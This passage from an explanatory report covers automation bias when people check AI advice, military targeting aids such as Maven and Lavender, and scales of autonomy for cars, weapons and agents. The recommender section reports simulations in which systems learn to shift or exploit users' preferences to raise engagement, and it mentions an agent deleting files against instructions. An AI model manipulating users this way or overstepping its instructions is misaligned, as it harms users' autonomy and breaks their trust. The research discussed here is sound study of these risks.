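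The remaining differences have several plausible causes, and the effort of checking is among the best supported. For the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables each from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that had supposedly come from an AI. People caught 82% of the errors when the figure was misspelled or made up, and about 77% when it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% when they had to apply a rule about what counts as a company's emissions.

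Half of the workers had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accurately cites this result as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI, but the effect was small. These workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no clear difference to their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best at a task they didn't fully understand. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but seeing why took specialist knowledge about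 emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Rejecting that figure counts as rejecting good advice, but it is weak evidence that people dislike algorithms.

Expertise and real stakes seem to help people catch bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments that had reached opposite conclusions about automation bias. Many of those that found it had recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven experiments that gave experts a task from their own work, four found no automation bias and three found much weaker evidence of it than the other experiments did. Seven experiments are few, and they also differed from the others in other ways, such as whether people had to predict the future or assess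 the present. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they watched their agents depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

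If checking a recommendation takes a minute and one in ten is wrong, a checker finds a mistake about every ten minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she finds one about every 17 hours of checking, and few people would keep looking. The more accurate machine can still be safer overall. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, 2% of recommendations are errors she misses. If 0.1% are wrong and she catches none, she misses only 0.1%. But this comparison treats all errors as equally bad, and a single command that deletes a company's database could do more harm than hundreds of small mistakes.

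### What helps

One of the better-supported remedies is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that earlier experiments found to reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche reach a similar conclusion. For example, a loan officer would read the file and write down "approve" or "refuse" before the software showed her the score. If her decision and the score conflicted, she would have a reason to look again. This uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

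Committing to an answer first also doesn't guarantee that people will catch bad advice. The physicians in the dermatology experiment did so and still abandoned more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The method also works poorly for coding agents, because a user can't guess which command the agent will try to run next. She can decide in advance what it may do, as Yan's rule-setters did, but 114 of their 140 rules were "ask me", which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer.

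Earlier research covered by *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. People can check the rows of a finished sudoku in a minute, for example, but they have no such quick check for a forecast of whether a patient will recover.

The drone experiment in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) shows that an explanation can mislead people. Online participants understood 62.5% of the situation correctly when the drones made a correct decision, but only 23% when the drones made a wrong one, because participants tended to believe the explanation. Five experts also accepted that the drones had found a person when no one was there. The FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation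 therefore protects patients best when that review is easy.

Showing people the case against the machine's answer may help more. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants could check the AI's answers online, and doing so made them more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

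Another approach is to have the machine withhold some predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduces the harm from wrong advice but increases false negatives, which in medicine means missing patients who have the condition. Designers can also have the software ask for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting users, who care a good deal about whether an action can be undone. This would save users' attention for the few prompts that need it, if the software can identify them.

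Recchia and colleagues summarise an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A loan officer is therefore most useful when she knows something the software doesn't, such as that a customer has paid an old hospital bill. Another reason to keep her, besides accuracy, is that meaningful human control requires someone who can answer for the decision.

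### Maven and Lavender

Armed forces now use decision support systems to help choose targets, where a person who accepts a wrong recommendation may kill someone. The American system, Maven, combines image recognition with data from many sources to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. For the 2026 war against Iran, they rely on a press report that Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. This is fairly good evidence that Maven saves time and staff, but it doesn't show how often the remaining staff notice a wrong target.

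Israel used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. How carefully people reviewed the recommendations is disputed. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think this was probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. However, they say this in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy.

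The two accounts differ on where the fault lies. An operator with a few seconds per target could hardly catch an error, so his approval would be a formality. If commanders set the standard, an operator who followed it might not be biased. Suppose they accept any match that the system rates at least 95% likely to be correct, and the ratings are accurate. Up to one in 20 accepted matches could then be the wrong person, even if every operator follows the procedure. The commanders would have chosen that error rate, much as the bank's manager chose to refuse everyone below 600. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that procedures that tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants can cause errors without bias in any individual.

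Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results give some reason to think such training could work. But the cadets judged only ten pictures, in a survey that took most of them about 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how they would do after 50 recommendations. By that point, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in 20.

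## Recommendation feeds and what their users want

If a pathologist accepts a wrong cell count, a colleague can find the mistake. Recommended videos can't be checked this way, because the only correct recommendation is whatever the user likes, and nobody approves each video before it appears. When a user skips cooking clips and watches football, the feed seems to obey her perfectly by showing more football, though what she likes today may depend partly on what it showed her last month.

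### How the loop works

Engineers call software that selects and orders items for each user a recommender system. It runs in a loop:

1. **Rank.** A model estimates how likely the user is to click on, like or keep watching each item, and the system puts the best-scoring items at the top.
2. **Respond.** The user clicks on some items and skips others.
3. **Record.** The system stores what it showed and what the user did.
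4. **Retrain.** The operator updates the model with the new records, and the ranking starts again.

Whether a recommendation system can score higher by changing its users depends on what its makers reward. A "myopic" system scores each item by the next click alone. Other systems are optimized for total engagement over a longer period, usually through reinforcement learning. In those systems, an item that gets few clicks today can still score well if it changes users in ways that lead to more clicks later, even if nobody deliberately programmed the system to do this.

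Suppose a woman used to click on 10% of the poker clips in her feed and now clicks on 40%. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The system learned a preference.** She always liked poker, and the feed has worked out which clips she enjoys. Its estimate changed, but she didn't.
- **The system shifted a preference.** She had no interest in poker until months of clips gave her one, and now she looks for it elsewhere too.
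- **The system exploited a weakness.** She is trying to stop gambling, but clicks when she is tired and wishes the clips would go away.

The record of clicks could be the same in all three cases. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the usual measures of engagement don't count a change in people's preferences as good or bad. A system could therefore replace someone's tastes entirely and still score well.

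### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The same kind of loop occurs in lending. If a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges her a higher interest rate, the higher payments make her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted.

In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose a model's parameters, θ, to make its average error (its "loss") as small as possible on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. This gives two different quantities to minimise:

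```
Performative risk:  PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)
Retraining:         next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss
                             on data from D(current θ)
```

Retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on that data. Performative risk includes this effect. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model.

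Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formulas work equally well for a feed. Say a feed forecasts whether football fans will watch a clip, and displays the clip more prominently when the forecast is higher. With a neutral forecast of 50%, 70% of fans watch. Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point:

share who watch = 0.70 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.50)

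Engineers who start with data from the neutral forecast will predict that 70% of users watch the clip. But the 70% forecast makes the clip more prominent, so 75% watch. They retrain the model to predict 75%, and 76.25% watch. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge on about 76.7%.

| Forecast | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
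| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The forecast of 90% is ten points too high, yet it has the smallest average error because it makes more fans watch, and people are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing. A system that minimises performative risk can therefore reduce its error by changing what its users do, even though its only goal is accuracy. Ordinary retraining stops at a forecast of 76.7%. An engineer who checked that forecast would find it accurate, although almost 7 in every 100 fans watch only because it is above neutral.

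Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is suitable and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) extends the analysis to models that strongly influence the data, assuming that part of what they predict, such as the intrinsic quality of a video, doesn't depend on them. But a stable feed isn't necessarily good for its users, because stability only means that the model fits the behaviour it helped to produce.

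### What simulated recommenders learn

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) examine what happens when a system learns to use its influence over users. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

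A realistic model therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's actual preferences. Recommendations can change these preferences, which affect later clicks and so the system's later reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this causal path "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits the path if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not change users' preferences.

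The test used five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The learning algorithm found a three-phase strategy. It tested which side the user was on, then mostly showed posts from the other side, which the user seldom clicked on, and finally switched to the user's own side. This can get more clicks than showing only posts from the user's own side. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring her to the limit, they would get one click and the remaining 20 left-wing posts would get 15, for a total of 16. The algorithm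 could not increase the centrist user's clicks this way, so it recommended centrist posts.

However, a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept learning to tamper when tampering added so little reward. The result also suggests that an operator could forbid tampering without losing much reward.

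The simulation also depends on the assumption that posts from the other side make people more partisan. Some research supports this, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which subscribing to news from the other side made people slightly less polarized.

Carroll and colleagues also used simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. They compared a myopic recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained a third recommender that was also rewarded for scoring well against the last two sets.

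| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it changed its users so much that their original selves would have got nothing from the same items. The myopic recommender also changed its users, though less. Carroll and colleagues describe the safeguards as slightly reducing engagement. But engagement fell from 7.49 with the long-term recommender to 5.28 with the safeguards, a drop of about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to consider small. Compared with the myopic recommender, the drop was only about 8%.

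Using a random feed as the standard for "natural" change is also debatable, since random videos influence people too. The method might treat someone's discovery of opera through a good recommendation as harm. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless changes, and they treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

Both studies rely largely on models and simulations. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a system could score better by changing its users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own setting highly abstracted. The results show that ordinary learning methods can learn to influence users this way when it helps them score better, but not that any company's feed has done so.

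### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with real users have mostly measured political attitudes, especially affective polarization (hostility towards the other party and its supporters). Researchers often measure this by asking people to rate a party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments together during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one in chronological order. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts by friends, pages and groups that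 shared the user's politics from 54% of the feed to 36%. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, had people deactivate their accounts.

Later researchers ran experiments without the platforms' cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in people's X feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Stray and colleagues tested five new rankings, designed to show more constructive posts or more news, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once.

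| Experiment | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | 6 weeks | Effects on polarization close to zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | 10 days, the last 7 with altered feeds | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
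| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | 7 weeks | Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching it off had no clear effect |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms | 6 months | Polarization 0.027 standard deviations lower; the gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees |

The Facebook and Instagram experiments found little change, but they don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently exclude only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of about that size on X, and Stray and colleagues found one less than a quarter of that size.

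Gauthier and colleagues also suggest why switching off an algorithm may reveal little about its influence. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after switching the algorithm off. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. But these people had chosen the chronological feed, which isn't the default, so they may respond differently from other users. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't affect polarization.

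The result from Stray and colleagues is also somewhat uncertain, because they tested ten main outcomes and the fall in polarization only just met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of roughly similar size by a different method. The new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. People also reported slightly worse experiences, so they don't necessarily prefer a feed that makes them less hostile.

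These experiments are good evidence that what a feed shows can change opinions a little. None of them tested whether a company's system had learned to change its users because doing so increases clicks, which is the risk raised by the simulations.

### Whose wants are they?

Philosophers use "personal autonomy" to mean governing oneself, or living by one's own values and desires. They disagree about when outside influence violates it.

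The defence of feeds starts from the fact that everyone's desires come from somewhere. A man who loves jazz because his sister played it all summer is not under her control. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether people want the desires that move them. An addict who hates his craving lacks a freedom that a contented jazz fan has. By this standard, a feed does no wrong if it gives someone an interest she is glad to have. If she isn't glad, she can mute the topic, change the settings or leave. Some people do use the settings. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were already on the chronological feed.

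Critics reply that this choice means little when people don't know what is influencing them. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A person who doesn't notice such influence has no reason to open the settings menu. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, though that figure includes control groups whose feeds were not re-ranked. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University that users basically could not notice the re-ranking.

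People who leave can also miss things they care about, such as matches their sports club announces only on Facebook. Leaving may come too late to undo the influence, as the results from X suggest. A defender could answer that those users themselves chose to follow the activists.

Secrecy can't be the whole problem, because hardly anyone knows how a feed ranks posts, and even chronological order has a hidden bias towards people who post often. A more useful test, from John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), is whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to it. If a user would have objected to her feed showing her infuriating posts because angry people click more, her resulting opinions are less her own, however sincerely she holds them. She may not mind learning that it suggested poker because people with similar tastes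 enjoyed it.

Christman's test explains why being able to leave isn't enough and why hidden influence isn't always wrong. But if a feed has turned someone into a zealot, she may approve of how it did so. Carroll and colleagues avoid this difficulty by also consulting the user's original preferences, but if every change had to satisfy those preferences, users could never outgrow their old tastes.

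### Why "override" is usually the wrong word

A system overrides a user only if it acts against her command. A click on a football clip is at most a request for that clip, not an instruction to leave her tastes unchanged, so a feed that plays every clip she clicks on while changing what she wants has not overridden her. "Influence" is the better word, or "manipulation" when the system exploits a weakness, as with the woman who is trying to stop gambling.

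"Override" is the right word when a feed goes against an instruction the user has given about the feed itself. If she mutes poker clips and the operator's software keeps inserting them because they earn more money, the software is obeying the operator and overriding her. The same is true if she selects chronological order and the app switches back a week later.

A feed can therefore fit the everyday claim that narrow systems never override anyone and still affect people before they act on its output. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw more hostile posts rated themselves, while scrolling, about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder on 100-point scales than the control group did, after only reading what was on the screen. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment, but those who had seen more hostile posts reported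 colder feelings towards the other party.

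## What autonomy means and how it is graded

A recommendation feed picks the next video and plays it without asking anyone, while a route planner picks a route but can't drive the car. Engineers would say the feed has more autonomy. The everyday argument depends on narrow systems having very little autonomy, because a person can reject an output only if the machine waits for an answer. But "autonomy" has several meanings, and the scales that grade it don't all measure the same thing.

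### Running alone, choosing means and choosing ends

In engineering, autonomy usually means how far a system carries out a task without human intervention. A thermostat, for example, can run a heating system all winter with nobody in the house.

Autonomy can also mean choosing the means to a goal. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car chooses the lane, the speed and when to turn. This is separate from being able to run unattended. A thermostat runs unattended but has no choice of means, because all it can do about a cold room is switch on the heating. A chess engine chooses its moves, but it can't play unattended if someone has to move the pieces for it.

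A system that chooses its own goals is autonomous in the most demanding sense, which is also the closest to the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law". People who worry about robots with minds of their own usually have this sense in mind, whereas a product advertised as fully autonomous usually just runs unattended. A coding agent that decides to write a test before it fixes a bug sets itself a goal, but only as a step towards the user's goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of a system's goals on a separate scale, and they reserve the top grade for systems that can generate their own goals without limit. None of the four systems they rated gets that grade. Waymo's car gets 4 out of 5 because it balances safety, speed and comfort on the way to a destination that someone else chose.

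### Capability, authority, generality and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately from how capable they make the agent. A powerful language model has little autonomy if it must ask before each step, while a thermostat is highly autonomous despite being barely capable.

Autonomy also differs from authority, which is what a system is allowed to do without asking permission. A user can allow a coding agent to run any command, but the agent has little autonomy if it still stops every few minutes to ask which design she prefers. An agent that deletes files after its user told it to leave them alone has acted autonomously but without authority.

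Greater generality, meaning a wider range of tasks a system can do, doesn't imply greater autonomy either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's car a 4 out of 5 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, although the chatbot handles more kinds of task. Narrow tasks are often the easiest to leave unattended, so a system's narrowness isn't evidence that a human is in charge.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention (loosely, whatever prompts an action) and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it processes many sums in the background, unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

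### Ten levels, from advice to independence

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, drew up the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In slightly simplified form, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
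|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
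| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Software that only recommends actions belongs at levels 2 to 4. At level 5 the system needs a human's approval before it acts (human in the loop), while at level 6 it acts unless a human stops it (human on the loop).

A Level 3 system can decide more than its level suggests. If recruitment software shows a manager the best 5 of 400 applications, it only recommends those five, but unless the manager looks further, it has rejected the other 395 without anyone reading them.

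Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe how a computer decides and acts, which leaves out much of what automation does. They divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

1. **Acquiring information:** a bank collects an applicant's payment records.
2. **Analysing it:** the bank estimates how likely the applicant is to miss payments.
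3. **Selecting a decision:** the bank chooses to approve or refuse.
4. **Carrying it out:** the bank pays out the loan or sends a refusal.

A credit score automates the second stage, and a cutoff at 600 automates the third. The SCHUFA case was about the boundary between them.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose a level for each stage by first considering how the automation would affect the people involved, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they may lose. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. A hospital might reasonably fully automate the collection of test results but keep the choice of treatment at level 3 or 4.

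### SAE's six levels for cars

The standards body SAE International grades cars by who does which part of the driving. Its standard J3016, last revised in 2021, has six levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
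| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a human could drive |

The biggest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she has to supervise constantly, even if she hasn't had to intervene for weeks. At Level 3 she can stop watching the road, but she must be ready to take over when the car alerts her.

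The levels don't measure how well a car drives. A slow shuttle that circles a closed campus without a driver can be Level 4, while a car that can cross a continent under supervision is Level 2. Under J3016, the level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can establish it conclusively. (How particular cars perform on the road is a separate question.)

J3016 also discourages the word "autonomous", partly on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they don't govern themselves. This is close to the everyday claim about narrow AI, but applied to cars with nobody at the wheel. It is true of the destination, which a passenger picks. But the driving task that J3016 grades doesn't include choosing the destination, and within that task a Level 4 car brakes and changes lanes without a command from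 anyone on board.

### The user's role

SAE's questions suit a machine with one job, but a software agent may have hundreds. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate their five levels using the same agent, model, tools and request at each level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
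|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share out a plan, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for feedback; the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
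| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its log or press an emergency off-switch |

("Operator" here means the person in charge of the work, not the company that deploys the agent.)

Level 4 works as intended only if users read what they approve. With users like Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, a level 4 agent would be close to level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of rubber-stamping but leave open how to prevent it. They also warn against treating a level 4 agent as much safer just because it can't finish a risky task alone, since the risk is similar if it needs only one click of approval.

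They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. A new tool or a new setting would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. To find the level, testers would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a required success rate, a user would help a little more in each round until it passed.

That test may not separate autonomy from capability as well as Feng and colleagues want. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent succeeds 70% of the time alone and 92% of the time with a user who approves or rejects its actions. It would get level 4. It may fail alone because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it makes mistakes that a user would catch. The grade would be the same in both cases, though the user's record of each exchange would help to distinguish them.

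Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead adapted SAE's levels to AI systems of every kind:

- **A.0:** the system can act only as the person directing it dictates.
- **A.1:** it automates a single task.
- **A.2:** it automates several tasks, but a person must stay ready to take over.
- **A.3:** it does most tasks alone and needs human input for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does everything alone in certain circumstances.
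- **A.5:** it does everything without oversight.

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both received an A.3. The grade seems low for AlphaGo, which chose all its own moves. The stated reason was that people had to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it followed tournament rules. But Waymo received an A.4, even though somebody has to order the car and it may ask for human help in unusual situations.

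### The AI Act and Directive 3000.09

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", meaning some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require little independence. A system that needs a person to enter the data still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The Act also lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, so software that only makes recommendations can be autonomous enough to qualify.

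The Act does not define the levels of autonomy, although it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their level of autonomy. Autonomy alone does not make something an AI system under the Act. The system must also infer how to produce its outputs, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. An ordinary thermostat and MCAS would therefore not qualify, however independently they operate.

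American weapons policy defines autonomy more precisely. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

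A missile that steers itself to its target is therefore semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Attacking radars is nonetheless a very narrow job.

According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to decide whether to attack. Armed forces that leave that decision to a person are using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could operate as an autonomous one.

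The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before deployment. Some defensive and non-lethal uses are exempt. The same rules apply to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a maker can't avoid review just by adding a mode in which a person picks the targets.

It is sometimes unclear whether a person has selected a target. A particular formation of enemy tanks can count as a selected target, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target the operator selected.

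CSIS sees a larger gap in the definition. If battle-management software picks the targets and simple drones fly to them, the drones select nothing, and people don't usually think of the software as a weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software. That seems consistent with the directive's own test, which concerns what is left for a human to decide.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and requires annual reviews. The update was due by September 3, 2026, and in late July Just Security described it as still pending.

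NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon's revised doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates them. That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. But a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

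### Five systems on two scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded only one of the five systems below, the driverless car. The other grades come from applying the two sets of definitions to how each system typically works, and another reader might set some of them one level higher or lower.

| System | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 3 or 4 | A.1 |
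| Credit score with a cutoff, as advice to a loan officer | 4 | A.1 |
| The same score and cutoff, with automatic refusals | 7 | A.1 |
| MCAS in its original form | Close to 10 | A.1 |
| Driverless car | 7 for driving, 1 for the destination | A.4 |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | 5 | A.2 |
| Coding agent that doesn't ask | 7 | A.3 |

The scales differ most in how they grade MCAS. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts it near the top because it moved the stabiliser without asking or telling the pilots. That grade would have been a more useful warning to pilots than the one from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which puts MCAS near the bottom because it did just one thing. The difference between A.1 and A.2 on their scale is largely the number of tasks, so it partly measures generality, which they otherwise treat as a separate property.

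But Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't describe MCAS well either. Its upper levels mostly cover whether the machine informs the human, with little about whether the human can interrupt it. MCAS activated without notifying the pilots, but it paused whenever they used their trim switches.

When the bank starts refusing people automatically, the credit score moves up three levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its autonomy level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale stays the same, because they would record the change as an increase in the system's power to act. The driverless car and the unsupervised coding agent both get a 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which doesn't measure how much of a job the machine can finish before it needs help.

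SAE's levels differ from both. A Level 2 car adjusts the steering many times a minute without asking, which would rate at least a 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. SAE puts it in the lower half of its own scale because the driver has to watch the road.

### What a single grade leaves out

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy has more than one dimension. They distinguished a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom from outside control, and a machine can have either without the other. They also objected to assigning one level of autonomy to a whole system, because the amount of autonomy varies with the task and the situation.

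A single number can hide which function the machine has taken over. Suppose someone rates two banks from 1 to 10 on each of the four stages of automation, then takes the average:

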